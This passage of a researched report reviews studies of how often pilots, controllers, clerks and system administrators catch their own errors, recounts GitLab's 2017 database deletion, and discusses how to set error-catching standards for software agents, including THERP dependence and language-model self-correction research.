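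Pilots also have to understand a knowledge-based error before they can describe it as one. In one report, a captain broke off an unstable landing approach below 100 feet. He didn't know that the aircraft would disconnect its automatic thrust control in those conditions, and he went too fast as he levelled off. He could report that he hadn't known this only because he found out before writing the report. If he hadn't, he would have described a problem with his speed, and Alexander might have classified the error differently. The sample probably over-represents mistakes that people eventually worked out for themselves.

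Her result is therefore weak evidence that people are good at noticing knowledge-based errors in real work. It does show that they sometimes notice them, which someone who had read only the nuclear study might doubt.

### The rates side by side

The method of counting affects the detection rate less for poor decisions than for slips. In Bove's data, controllers noticed 5 of 39 of their own poor decisions in the Swedish investigations (13%) and 5 of 37 in the simulator (14%). In interviews about critical incidents, which also covered errors by pilots, the person who made the decision had noticed 11 of 48 (23%). People rarely correct a bad decision within seconds, so a method that misses quick corrections leaves out few cases. The share that other people noticed varied much more. It was 15% in the investigations, 57% in the simulator, where an instructor was listening, and 52% in the interviews,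 where controllers liked to talk about errors they had spotted in others.

The overall rates below cover very different sets of errors, so the denominator matters as much as the percentage.

| Study | Method | Denominator | Noticed by the person who erred | Noticed by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woods, nuclear operators | Simulated emergencies | Errors of diagnosis, number not given | 0% | Some, no figure given |
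| Bove, trainee controllers | Simulator recordings | 243 errors, including quick corrections | 35% | 43% |
| Barker, nurses | Observer on the ward | 93 errors in doses given or missed | 0% | No figure given |
| Airline audits cited by Thomas and Petrilli | Observer on the flight | Crew errors, possibly including violations | At least 50% for the whole crew | Included in the crew's figure |
| Bove, Swedish controllers | Official investigations | 80 errors connected with incidents | 30%, in time to act | 28%, in time to act |
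| Alexander, airline pilots | Pilots' own reports | 224 errors that somebody noticed | 24% (21% in her tables) | 76% (79%) |
| Degani and colleagues, airline pilots | Pilots' own reports | 371 altitude deviations | No figure given | 49% by controllers alone |

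## Errors by people who type commands into computers

An engineer at a terminal usually works alone, unlike pilots and controllers, who work within earshot of people who can correct them. If she types a **dangerous command**, one that, if wrong, causes loss that is hard or impossible to undo, she is probably the only person who can stop it. The closest evidence on how often people stop their own dangerous commands comes from office clerks, spreadsheet users and system administrators, and from one accident that the company involved described in detail.

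### Office clerks

In *Error handling in office work with computers* (1993), Brodbeck, Zapf and colleagues observed 198 clerks in German firms and analysed 1,155 of their errors. The clerks spent about 10% of their computer time dealing with errors. For more than 11% of the errors, they needed support from a source such as a colleague, an advisory service, a manual or the program's help pages. The time and support they needed varied with the kind of error.

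The clerks therefore needed no support for almost 89% of their errors. This figure can include errors they never noticed or noticed but did not correct, so it isn't a correction rate.

In the field study by Zapf et al., computer users noticed 96.5% of their own errors, a larger share than in the two accompanying word-processing experiments or in Rizzo's database task (86%). Errors in complex tasks were harder to notice. At least in routine office work, knowing the system and caring about the result seem to help people notice errors more than interruptions hinder them.

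The true share of errors that clerks catch may be lower than the observed share. An observer beside a clerk doesn't know which name or figure the clerk meant to type, and often learns of an error only when the clerk goes back to fix it. Software has trouble detecting these errors too, since a wrong name is usually valid input. Zapf et al. found that half of the errors could be detected only by the user, and that the computer helped with no more than 22%.

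Prümper, Zapf and colleagues (1992), in *Some surprising differences between novice and expert errors in computerized office work*, observed 174 clerks and found that experts made no fewer errors than novices, except for errors caused by a lack of knowledge. A firm therefore can't expect to prevent slips by giving the work to its most senior engineer. The experts did spend less time handling their errors, which matters if an error can be undone for only a short time.

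### Spreadsheets

Typing a spreadsheet formula is more like typing a command than writing a letter is, because the formula acts on data that the user may not be looking at. But most spreadsheet research tests how well people find errors that someone else made or that an experimenter planted.

Spreadsheet inspectors do worse than the clerks. According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), people write 95% to 98% of their formulas correctly, but someone who inspects a spreadsheet alone finds only 50% to 60% of the planted errors, even after looking at every formula. If an accountant gets 97% of 1,000 formulas right, an inspector who finds 60% of the 30 errors will leave 12 in place.

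*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. The rate for a particular error can be far lower. Of 14 errors that differed in complexity, participants found three less than 10% of the time and half less than 40% of the time. *Spreadsheet Errors* reports that inspectors come close to a 90% detection rate only for typing and pointing errors in short formulas and do much worse with omissions and faulty logic.

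People also find it hard to spot errors that arose naturally. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), inspectors found 54 of 97 such errors (56%), including 48% of the mistakes and 69% of the execution errors. The counts for the two types add up to only 50, but inspectors found a larger share of the execution errors however the other four are classified. Two programs that check spreadsheets automatically succeeded less than 2% of the time, even for execution errors.

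These rates are most relevant to a colleague who reads a deletion script before it runs. *Thinking is Bad* gives similar figures for code inspection, in which programmers find 40% to 60% of errors alone and 70% to 80% in a group.

### System administrators

Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson examined three large internet services in *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* and found that operator error was the largest single cause of failure at two of them. In *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services* (2004), Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues built an auction site modelled on eBay and asked 21 volunteers to maintain and repair it so the researchers could observe such errors. The volunteers were 14 graduate students, five professional programmers and two operations staff from the department. The researchers gave them written instructions,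 a diagram of the system and a display of how many requests the site was handling, and recorded every command.

In 43 sessions the volunteers made 42 errors. The paper calls all of them mistakes, although some were clearly lapses. Twenty-four of the errors were wrong settings and 14 were incorrect restarts, such as launching an old copy of the web server. Nineteen of the 42 immediately reduced the number of requests the site could handle.

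Nagaraja and colleagues describe what happened next for some of the errors:

| Error | Operators | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left a new server out of one line of a settings file | 3 | The server received no requests | Never noticed |
| Installed the database on the slower disk | 1 | The site ran slower than it should | Never noticed |
| Entered the same server name twice | 2 | Capacity fell by 50% to 90% | Gave up after 20 minutes on average |
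| Made a syntax error in a settings file | 1 | Requests stopped reaching the application | Gave up after 10 minutes |
| Did not give the application access to the database | 2 | The whole site went down | One fixed it in 45 minutes, the other didn't look for the cause |
| Forgot to change a settings file at all | 1 | A new server received no requests | Fixed in 24 minutes |
| Started a server program without the necessary rights | 2 | Capacity fell | Fixed in 22 minutes on average |
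| Launched the wrong copy of the web server | 1 | The whole site went down | Fixed in 10 minutes |
| Set up an upgraded web server wrongly | 2 | Capacity fell | Fixed in 10 and 13 minutes |
| Crashed a working server during a repair | 1 | The remaining server was overloaded | Noticed after 20 minutes |

The operators corrected 7 of these 16 errors. The paper doesn't say whether they corrected most of the other 26, so the correction rate for all 42 could be anywhere from 17% to 79%. The paper also gives no overall self-detection rate. *Human-Aware Computer System Design* argues that designers need to know the causes, types and likelihoods of human errors to build dependable systems. For the command line, they would also need to know how often operators notice a wrong command, which these experiments don't establish.

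Operators often found it easier to notice that something was wrong than to fix it. Those who brought down the site could see the drop on the display, but typically needed between 10 and 45 minutes to correct it. The operator who made the syntax error saw the problem on the display and stared at it for ten minutes without finding the cause.

A wrong diagnosis also led to further errors. Some operators followed a suggestion in a log message and changed settings throughout the system. Three of the four experts who had to find a failing disk had not found it after an average of two hours. Two of those three had read messages reporting the disk fault and ignored them.

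### The GitLab database deletion

GitLab runs a website where software teams store code and discuss their work. In January 2017 it had two database servers, a primary that served customers and a secondary that held a standby copy. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how an engineer meant to clear the secondary but deleted the primary's data instead.

That evening, spam and a background job overloaded the database, and the secondary fell so far behind that it needed a fresh copy. An engineer emptied the secondary's data directory and started the program that copies the database across. The program hung and printed nothing useful. It was waiting for the primary to start sending data, which was normal, but GitLab's instructions didn't mention this. The engineers changed settings, restarted the database and tried again.

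At about 23:30 UTC, one of the operators suspected that the earlier attempts had left files on the secondary and decided to clear the directory again. He believed he was working on the secondary but ran the deletion on the primary.

GitLab's two accounts agree that nearly all the data was gone by the time the engineer stopped the deletion, but they differ on how soon he noticed his mistake. In its first post, a day after the deletion, GitLab (2017) wrote that he noticed "after a second or two" and that about 4.5 GB of 300 GB was left when he stopped the command. The postmortem says he stopped the command a second or two after he noticed, so it doesn't establish how long the deletion had been running.

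The deletion was a slip, because he meant to do it on a different machine. He had a reason to delete something only because of an earlier mistake, his theory that leftover files were blocking the copy. On the right machine, that mistake would have done almost no harm, since the directory there was already empty or nearly empty.

The operator noticed his own error, so it would count towards a self-detection rate. But stopping the command only limited the damage and couldn't restore the deleted files. The recovery window was shorter than the time he needed to notice and react. Noticing a second earlier might have saved more files, but a database with half its files missing would probably have been just as unusable.

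The company then found that its other copies were missing:

- The engineers had already wiped the secondary.
- The daily backup had been failing because the backup program was version 9.2 and the database was version 9.6. The program sent warnings by email, but the mail server rejected them.
- GitLab had never switched on its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers.

It did have two snapshots made for testing. The automatic one was almost 24 hours old. The other was about six hours old, and according to the first post, the engineer who deleted the database had made it himself. He had wanted recent data for an experiment on spreading the database's load.

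Copying the data back took about 18 hours because the test system used slow disks. GitLab finished the restoration around 18:00 UTC the next day. It permanently lost about six hours of changes, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Customers' code survived because GitLab stored it separately.

GitLab's *How is team-member-1 doing?* (2017) announced the engineer's promotion to senior developer, for which he had qualified just before the accident. It also credited him with moving the database to version 9.6 "without a single glitch", although GitLab had already reported that the company's backup program didn't work with that version. He was working late when the accident happened. InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) lists fatigue among the causes, and GitLab's first post mentions his frustration and his earlier plan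 to stop at about 23:00 local time.

How much harm a deletion does depends on whether a copy exists elsewhere. A company that loses six hours of its customers' comments can't recreate them, but it can reinstall a deleted program. GitLab's *Incident review for 2022-11-30* (2022) describes an outage in which engineers discovered that Consul, a program that other parts of the site depended on, had disappeared from production. They reinstalled it, it started quickly, and the databases recovered.

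### Making errors visible before they do harm

Many terminal commands print nothing when they succeed, and some print nothing while they wait or fail. Because of this silence, GitLab's engineers misunderstood what the copying program was doing and didn't notice that backups had failed. In the auction experiments, three operators added a server that never received a request, and nothing on their screens drew attention to the problem. Rizzo and colleagues advise designers to show users the results of an action as soon as possible. A line reading "waiting for the primary to send data" might have prevented the GitLab deletion by removing the reason for it.

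Feedback also has to be specific. The display in the auction experiments showed operators that the site was failing but not which setting caused the failure. Rizzo and colleagues designed error messages for a steelworks production-scheduling program with a "Since..." button that opened a list of everything wrong with the command. Ordinary messages often report only the first fault, so the user finds out about the second only after correcting the first.

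Their advice most relevant to wrong-window slips is to make actions more perceptible, so that actions with different goals look or feel different to perform. In their software for teaching history to children, clicking an icon normally triggered an action, but in help mode it explained what the icon was for. Users didn't realise that a click could bring up an explanation, so the designers let them get it by moving the pointer over the icon.

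At a terminal, the same keystrokes can delete a test database or a live one. The names of GitLab's servers, db1.cluster.gitlab.com and db2.cluster.gitlab.com, differed by one digit. Afterwards the company planned to change the text shown before each command so that engineers could more easily tell machines apart, but it gives no figures on whether this worked. Rizzo and colleagues say, also without giving figures, that their guidelines eliminated users' original errors or greatly reduced their impact.

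Confirmation prompts are a more doubtful remedy. If a program had asked GitLab's engineer whether he was sure about deleting the directory, he would presumably have said yes, because he did want to delete a directory of that name. People who see the same question before every deletion are also likely to answer it by habit. Neither Rizzo and colleagues nor Nagaraja and colleagues tested such prompts, so this is an inference from how habits work. GitLab focused on recovery instead of restricting commands, reasoning that a safer delete command protects against only one of the many ways to lose data.

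A **dry run**, which lists what a command would do without doing it, would have given the operator better information. He expected a nearly empty directory. A list showing 300 GB of files on db1 would have contradicted that expectation while the files still existed, if he had read it.

Nagaraja and colleagues measured how many errors were caught by checks that run before a change goes live. The simplest check was a syntax checker built into a newer version of the web server, which refused to start with invalid settings. It caught three errors, but it couldn't detect wrong settings that had valid syntax.

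The researchers' own system, called validation, was more thorough. An operator took a server out of the live site, made the changes, and then ran the server in isolation on copies of real customers' requests. The system compared the server's replies with those of a server known to work, and the operator returned it to the live site only if the replies matched. By replaying recorded errors, the researchers estimated that validation would have caught 28 of the 42 errors (67%), compared with 17 (40%) for testing on a separate copy of the site. Testing on a separate copy catches fewer errors because the operator still has to change settings when moving the work to the live site, and can make a new error while doing so.

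Validation was much better at finding errors with an immediate effect (24 of 31) than latent ones, which would do harm only later (4 of 11). Seven students tried it in eight new sessions and made nine errors, of which validation caught six. One student gave up after 35 minutes because he couldn't get a web server to pass validation, but no customer would have noticed his failure. Copying requests for validation took up 24% to 39% of a live web server's processing capacity before the researchers found ways to reduce the load.

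Operators can undo a change only after it has taken effect. Nagaraja and colleagues point out that, with undo alone, every error their team observed except the latent ones would therefore have affected customers. Undo is still valuable when the alternative is permanent loss. If GitLab's engineer had renamed the directory instead of deleting it, the site would have gone down, but he could have restored the directory by changing the name back. Delayed deletion provides this protection automatically by hiding data first and erasing it later. After the accident, GitLab began taking hourly snapshots, which would limit a similar loss to about an hour of data instead of six.

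An **activity log** can help with lapses, since an engineer who isn't sure whether she made a backup can look it up. The steelworks program recorded each command, the time, and the window in which the operator entered it. The window record could also reveal a wrong-window slip, but only after the command had run. Logs do little for people who don't read them or who read the wrong ones, as the three operators with the idle server did.

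Haubert (2004) writes that tools that automate routine jobs such as backups reduce careless errors but may leave experienced administrators less skilled and less familiar with their systems. Automation can also leave nobody checking that the job still works. GitLab's postmortem found that nobody had regularly tested its automatic backups because nobody was responsible for them.

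## From human catch rates to a baseline for software agents

A company that lets a software agent delete databases has to decide how good the agent must be at catching its own errors. The human rates offer a tempting standard, and the argument for using them has three premises:

1. People catch a known share of their own errors.
2. That share is acceptable for the authority they hold.
3. An agent makes comparable errors and has comparable time to undo them.

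Therefore, the argument concludes, an agent with the same authority should catch at least the same share of its errors.

Even if the premises are true, they support a slightly different conclusion. If an engineer may keep her permissions while catching 60% of her errors, then an agent that makes the same errors and catches 60% may keep its permissions too. But an agent that catches only 50% could still be fit for the job if it makes a tenth as many errors. The words "at least" are justified only if "comparable errors" are equally frequent as well as similar in kind.

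### How large the human share is

The usual starting point is SKYbrary's set of averages, whose source is uncertain. Weighted by each level's share of all errors, they give overall rates of about 81% for errors noticed and 60% for errors noticed and corrected:

| Level | Share of errors | Noticed | Share × noticed | Noticed and corrected | Share × corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 61% | 86% | 52.5% | 70% | 42.7% |
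| Rule-based | 27% | 73% | 19.7% | 50% | 13.5% |
| Knowledge-based | 11% | 70% | 7.7% | 25% | 2.8% |
| Total | 99% | | 79.9% | | 59.0% |

The shares add up to only 99%, presumably because of rounding, so the last step is to divide both totals by 0.99.

The mix of errors varies with the kind of work. The next table keeps the same averages and changes only the mix. All the mixes except SKYbrary's are invented.

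| Skill-based / rule-based / knowledge-based | Noticed | Noticed and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 / 0, routine work | 85% | 68% |
| 61 / 27 / 11, SKYbrary's mix | 81% | 60% |
| Equal thirds | 76% | 48% |
| 20 / 20 / 60, unfamiliar work | 74% | 39% |

The self-detection rate barely changes, but the correction rate falls by almost half. An agent that rarely mistypes a command but sometimes misjudges what a server is for probably belongs near the bottom of the table, so its human benchmark would be about 39%. This is awkward for a safety standard, because an agent would have to catch a smaller share of its errors when more of them come from bad judgement.

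The 81% figure includes errors that people notice too late, and the 60% figure includes repairs they make after the damage, so neither applies to a command that takes effect at once. If the command also can't be undone, an engineer can catch only the errors she notices before she presses Enter. A rough estimate from Sellen's diaries put these at about a quarter.

An agent's catch rate also depends on when the count starts. A person types a command letter by letter, so an observer can count every wrong letter she deletes as a caught error. An agent may produce the whole command and submit it in one step. If the count starts at submission, the agent's catch rate for commands that take effect immediately is zero by definition, however careful it was beforehand. A fair comparison has to start the count at the same point for both. If that point is the first draft, the count has to include commands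 that the agent wrote in its working notes and then rejected.

### Whether that share is acceptable

Most companies give engineers access to live databases without knowing what share of their own errors the engineers catch. They tolerate the errors that engineers miss partly because colleagues, backups and automatic checks deal with some of them. In Bove's simulator, more of the trainees' errors were first noticed by other people than by the trainees themselves.

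Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, estimated error probabilities for plant staff and advised analysts to give "not much, if any" credit for people checking their own work. They assumed that a second person checking with a written list would have a 10% chance of missing an error. Operators still hold authority over reactors, so an industry can accept that authority while counting on almost no self-correction.

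The advice may be compatible with an 81% self-detection rate, although it looks much harsher, because the handbook's error probabilities draw partly on incident records and other applied data. Those sources probably leave out most errors that people fix within seconds.

Companies may also accept an arrangement because they don't know how it works in practice. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector had to look up the correct setting for a torque wrench and then watch the meter over the assembler's shoulder. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler what the setting should be, and the assembler looked back at the inspector rather than at the meter until the inspector said it was fine. An analyst who assumed the inspector caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the chance of a bad joint by a factor of ten.

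Companies have employed engineers for decades, know roughly what outages cost them, and have decided to keep going. A defender of the argument could reasonably cite this as evidence of what companies will accept, and for many companies it may be the best evidence. But they accepted engineers' errors with safeguards in place: a colleague nearby, backups, and a manager who can revoke the engineer's access. If a company gives an agent the engineer's permissions and then dismisses the colleague, it can no longer infer much from that experience. The customers who lose data also didn't agree to a 60% correction rate.

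An average for "people" also doesn't show how employers select workers. Swain and Guttmann point out that employers usually retrain, reassign or dismiss workers who perform far below their group. They cite an analysis of six months of defects at an electronics plant in which, leaving out extreme cases, the worst workers made only about twice as many defects as the best. Engineers with access to a live database have presumably gone through similar selection, but the students who solved Allwood's statistics problems hadn't, so the students' rates may be the wrong baseline for this level of authority.

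### Whether an agent's errors and recovery windows are comparable

The system usually determines how long an operator has to stop or undo a command, so a human and an agent using the same system have the same time limit, but the agent can do much more within it. An engineer who deletes the wrong table and takes 30 seconds to notice has probably done little else in the meantime. An agent may have issued another 50 commands in that time, some of which depend on the deletion, so undoing the original error is no longer enough.

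The difference in speed can also favour the agent. A program can read the output of every command as soon as it appears, and it doesn't get tired. Its designers can force it to list the files before each deletion. People are much less dependable about such routines. Swain and Guttmann estimated that people fail to use a checklist properly about half the time, where proper use means ticking off each step before starting the next. Some of their reviewers thought even this was optimistic.

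An agent may not get the later chances to catch an error that people get. The aircraft engineers Saward studied remembered loose bolts while walking, showering or watching television. If an agent's session ends when it reports that the task is complete, it will have no later chance to notice a missing backup unless someone has scheduled a review.

The agent's errors may not fit neatly into slips, lapses and mistakes either. If a person issued a command with an option that doesn't exist, an interviewer could ask whether she mistyped a real option or thought the false one existed. If an agent did the same, its explanation might not describe what caused the error, so researchers might not be able to tell whether its mix of errors is closer to 61/27/11 or 20/20/60. The human benchmark is 60% for the first mix and 39% for the second.

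Errors by several agents may also cluster. Ten copies of one model are more likely than ten engineers to interpret a misleading server label the same way, so they could delete ten live databases on the same morning. A company would find ten losses at once harder to absorb than ten spread over a year, even if the agents caught the same share of their errors as the engineers did.

Researchers could measure the differences between people and agents by giving both the same jobs on the same test system, with the same traps and the same ways of undoing commands. The tests would have to cover each kind of work separately, because an agent that matches people at clearing log files may not match them at repairing a database.

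### Dependence between an error and its check

An operator who rereads a command checks it with the same beliefs that led them to write it. **Dependence** is the degree to which failing at a task makes failing to check it properly more likely. Swain and Guttmann's handbook describes a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which includes a way to calculate the effect of dependence.

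Suppose a check would, on its own, miss an error with probability *p*. THERP moves this probability one twentieth of the way towards 1 at low dependence, one seventh at moderate dependence and half at high dependence. At low dependence, the chance of missing the error is therefore (1 + 19*p*)/20.

| Dependence | Chance that the check fails after an error | If *p* = 0.1 | If *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
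| Zero | *p* | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*)/20 | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*)/7 | 22.9% | 15.1% |
| High | (1 + *p*)/2 | 55% | 50.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the equations in this form. The equations agree with the figures in the 1980 draft of the handbook, which for *p* = 0.1 are 0.15, 0.23, 0.55 and 1.0 at the four levels of dependence above zero. The low-dependence equation also exactly reproduces one of the draft's worked examples, in which a probability of 0.003 becomes 0.05285.

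The last two columns show how much a more careful check helps. With no dependence, a check that is ten times as careful misses a tenth as many errors. At high dependence, the same improvement lowers the share of missed errors only from 55% to 50.5%. So if the first check was a quick glance by the person who wrote the command, a slower look by the same person may achieve very little, and checking in a different way would help more.

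Swain and Guttmann chose the weights of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 by judgement, because they gave believable answers, and called them interim values. They had considered spacing the levels at a quarter, a half and three quarters, but decided the jump from zero to low dependence was too big. With that spacing, two tasks that each fail 1% of the time would both fail about 0.25% of the time at low dependence, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. Yang and Park write that analysts have used the equations unchanged for more than four decades, even though Swain and Guttmann recommended in their handbook revising the values when data became available.

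Their own preliminary data suggest that the weights could be much too low for some tasks. Student operators started up a simulated reactor, and the researchers estimated how much failing one step raised the chance of failing a later one. In eight example pairs of steps, the weight ranged from about 20% to 100%, all above THERP's value for moderate dependence. But each estimate relies on only one or two trials in which a student failed both steps. A pair that no student failed together would have had a weight of zero, and the eight examples include no such pair. The study also measured dependence between successive steps, which may differ from the dependence between a step and a check of that step.

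Herberger and Boring object that THERP's levels don't span the range of dependence consistently. For example, there is no level between high and complete dependence. Swain and Guttmann left this gap deliberately, because a value inside it would hardly change the joint probability of failure. High dependence already has a weight of one half, so moving to complete dependence can at most double that probability. A factor of two is small in a rough estimate of reactor safety, but large for a company deciding whether a second look at a command is worthwhile.

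Swain and Guttmann's example of a man checking his own tax return helps show which level of dependence fits a person rereading a command. If he adds up a column again from top to bottom, they assign high dependence. If he adds it from bottom to top, dependence is low, though not zero, because he may again read a badly written 3 as an 8. If he waits a day and recalculates without looking at his earlier work, they treat the two attempts as independent. But if he has misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, they expect high or complete dependence even after a day, because he will probably misunderstand it again.

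An engineer who rereads a delete command right after typing it is like someone who checks a sum by adding the column from the top again. High dependence seems right if the error is a typo. If she typed the correct command in the wrong window, rereading it won't reveal the mistake, so dependence is complete unless she also looks at the server's name. That is a different kind of check, like adding the column from the bottom. If she is wrong about what the server is for, dependence is complete even if she checks the name.

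A model that rereads its own command is in much the same position, because the reasoning behind the command is usually still in the model's input. If that reasoning mistakes db1 for the standby copy, a command that empties db1 will look correct on every reading, so it is sensible to assume high or complete dependence. A missing quotation mark is visible in the command itself, which makes low or moderate dependence more plausible. These levels are guesses based on an analogy with people, and only tests on agents can show whether they are right.

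However, a company can arrange a fresh check more easily with a model than with a person. The taxpayer needs a day to forget the earlier reasoning, but a new copy of the model can check the command against the task immediately, without seeing that reasoning. This should help catch errors in the reasoning. It probably won't help much with an ambiguous instruction, because the new copy has the same training. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume more dependence between people with similar training and responsibilities, and two copies of one model are more similar than any two people.

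For the same reason, asking a model to check a command ten times doesn't provide ten independent checks. Even human inspectors have this limit. In a 1969 experiment described in the handbook, experienced inspectors at an electronics plant found 45% of the defects in the first inspection and about 15% more in each of the next two, bringing the total to 75%. Three independent inspections that each found 45% would have found 83%. After the sixth inspection, they found almost nothing new. Swain and Guttmann recommend giving no credit for more than two checkers on a routine task.

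Evidence from the system itself can break the dependence. In another of their examples, a technician sets up his test equipment wrongly and then uses it to check three instruments, so all three seem slightly out of adjustment. They assume he will adjust the first without suspicion, but give him a 90% chance of becoming suspicious and finding the faulty setup when the second also seems wrong. An agent that empties three directories and finds far more data than expected in each has the same kind of clue, but by the second directory it has already lost the contents of the first.

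### Human parity and a harm budget

Under **human parity**, an agent has to catch at least the share of its errors that a person would catch. Under a **harm budget**, a company decides how many uncaught errors it will accept in a given period and calculates the catch rate it needs to stay within that limit.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent issues 10,000 commands a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong. It makes ten errors a day, and if it catches 60% of them, the human figure, four get through. That is generous, since the human figure includes errors corrected after the damage. If the company will accept one uncaught error every ten days, the agent has to catch 99 of the 100 errors it makes in that time.

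The required catch rate is **1 − *B*/(*N* × *e*)**, where *N* is the number of commands a day, *e* is the error rate and *B* is the number of uncaught errors allowed a day. If the agent makes no more errors than the budget allows, the required rate is zero. The table applies the same budget of one uncaught error in ten days to other invented cases.

| Commands a day | Error rate | Errors a day | Uncaught per day at 60% | Catch rate needed |
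|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 40 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.4 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0% |

The bottom row could describe one engineer who makes one error every ten days. She stays within the budget even if she catches none of them, and if she catches 60%, she misses only one every 25 days. That catch rate seems adequate for her, but at the same rate, an agent that issues 100 times as many commands would miss four errors a day.

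The best argument for human parity is that customers would be no worse off. If the agent does the work of 100 such engineers, those engineers would also let through four errors a day in total, the same as an agent that makes and corrects errors at their rates. Insisting on 99% would leave the work to people who fall far short of 99% themselves. With parity, the company also doesn't have to set a number for acceptable harm, which few managers would want to defend to customers.

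This case holds only for work that people would otherwise have done. Commands take less effort when an agent issues them, so a company that used to clean up its databases once a month may start doing it every night. The extra commands bring extra errors, which engineers would not have made because they would not have run those commands.

Parity can also penalise an agent for making fewer errors. In SKYbrary's proportions, 99 errors would include 61 skill-based, 27 rule-based and 11 knowledge-based errors. At the average human rates, people would leave about 40 of them uncorrected. An agent that never made skill-based errors but otherwise matched people would make 38 errors and correct about 16, or 43%. It would fail a 60% standard despite leaving only 22 errors uncorrected. An agent that made hundreds of trivial typing errors and fixed them all would pass.

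A harm budget avoids this problem because it counts the errors that get through. Nuclear engineers reason in a similar way. In one of Swain and Guttmann's examples, a technician tests a backup generator every week and has a 1% chance of forgetting to reconnect it. An inspector has a 10% chance of missing this, so one test in 1,000 leaves the plant without its backup for a week. A further check four days after the test, with a 5% chance of missing the problem, reduces the share of time without a backup from 0.1% to about 0.06%. The analyst wants to know how often the generator will be unavailable when the plant needs it, which depends only partly on the inspector's catch rate.

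A budget also gives the company more ways to meet the standard. Alexander lists three ways to reduce errors or their consequences: preventing them, detecting them, and making systems tolerate them. Parity in catch rates rewards only detection. Under a budget, a company could instead use an agent that makes fewer errors, or keep deleted data for a week so that a wrong deletion can do less harm. Alexander points out that tolerance doesn't remove the need for detection. In the deletion example, somebody has to notice within the week that the data is missing.

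Some uncaught errors also matter more than others, but under a single budget a badly sorted report counts as much as a lost database. A company could set a separate budget for dangerous commands. If one command in 50 is dangerous and the error rate is the same as for other commands, the agent makes 73 dangerous errors a year. To let only one through, it would have to catch 98.6% of them.

The main weakness of a harm budget is that somebody has to choose it. The company is the obvious candidate, but its customers bear much of the loss, so it may set a generous budget. A strict budget is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that an agent misses fewer than 1% of its errors, testers would need to see it catch about 300 in a row. At ten errors a day this would take a month, and an auditor would have to find every error the agent made in that time. Testers could plant errors to save time, but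 an agent may be better or worse at catching planted errors than its own.

Adding a second check may not be enough to meet the budget either. In the main example, four errors a day get past the agent. An independent check that misses 10% of them would let through 0.4 a day, which is four times the budget. At high dependence, the same check would let through 2.2 a day. Even at low dependence, THERP's equation puts the miss rate at one in twenty or more, so a check that never failed on its own would still miss one error every five days, twice as many as the company allows. The exact minimum depends on a weight that Swain and Guttmann chose by judgement, but any dependence limits what a more careful check can achieve. To get below that limit, the company would have to make the check more independent, reduce the number of errors, or give itself more time to undo them.

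## How often language-model agents catch their own errors

To apply a human benchmark or a harm budget to an agent, a company needs to know how often the agent catches its own errors. Research from 2025 and 2026 covers parts of this question, mostly in tests where nothing of value was at stake. None of the studies below measures how often agents catch their errors before those errors cause harm.

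An agent can notice an error while it is still composing a command, when it reads the output, or after a person objects.

### The same error from the model and from the user

Early experiments on self-correction, from 2023 onwards, found that language models gave themselves poor feedback unless someone supplied the right answers. The experiments didn't show whether a model lacked the knowledge to correct an error or had it but didn't use it.

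In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the wrong answer is already in the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. A model that corrects the user's error but not the same error in its own reply evidently had the knowledge it needed.

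The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 multi-step maths problems with planted errors, and 448 problems in which language models had originally made the errors. Tsui ran it on 14 open models of the older kind that answer without a long stretch of reasoning first, and calculated a "blind spot" for each:

**Blind spot = 1 − (share answered correctly after the model's own error ÷ share answered correctly after the user's error)**

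The average blind spot was 64.5%, meaning that the models reached the right answer 64.5% less often, on average, when the error was their own than when it was the user's. This differs from the share of their own errors that they failed to correct. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error is the user's, and in 28 of 100 when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 65% but fails to correct 72% of its own errors. Two commercial models had smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

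Most of these errors were planted, so the models might never have made them. Tsui therefore also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected in maths and factual questions, and moved them into the user's message. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. This counts against having a fresh copy of a model check a command. However, in the main design the user didn't ask for a check, so the models might catch more if asked explicitly.

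Tsui reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, to roughly 7%, by adding the word "Wait" after the error. The effect resembles that of the "stop, look and listen" prompt on naval aircraft engineers. But Tsui added "Wait" only after wrong answers. An agent that pauses after every command will mostly pause after correct ones, and might wrongly reject some of them.

Tsui traces the problem to training data. The typical answer among the ordinary example answers that developers use for training contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". The typical example contains 30 such words in one large collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%. Models that reason at length before acting, as many current agents do, probably have a smaller blind spot than the 14 models Tsui tested.

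Nothing was executed in this experiment, so every correction came in time to prevent harm. An agent would do the equivalent if it wrote in its notes that db1 is the standby copy, then retracted the claim before sending the command.

### Whether agents stop before a destructive command

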